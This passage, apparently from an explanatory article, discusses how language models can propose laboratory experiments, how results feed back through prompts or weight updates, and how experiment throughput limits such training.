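A language model can help with such open-ended choices because it was trained on scientific literature. In the simplest arrangement, the model proposes a batch of experiments, automated equipment runs them, and software adds the results to the prompt for the next proposal. The model can use the results for the rest of the project, but its weights don't change, so a new project starts without the results unless someone adds them to the new prompt.

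Language models can choose experiments well without any further training. In the *TasteVal* test of AI research, models chose computer experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. In a chemistry laboratory, a model would also have to deal with contaminated samples and faulty instruments. Bayesian optimization estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which a language model doesn't necessarily do, so a laboratory might let the language model suggest materials and a statistical model choose the quantities.

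To change the weights, the developer would have to reward the model's proposals according to the experimental results, as the cooling and robot projects trained their networks on physical outcomes. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how small the experiments are and how many can run at once. A standard 384-well laboratory plate can hold one tiny reaction per well. If each reaction takes a day, two plates are enough for a daily update based on 512 attempts. A pilot plant that makes one batch per week would need almost ten years for the same update.
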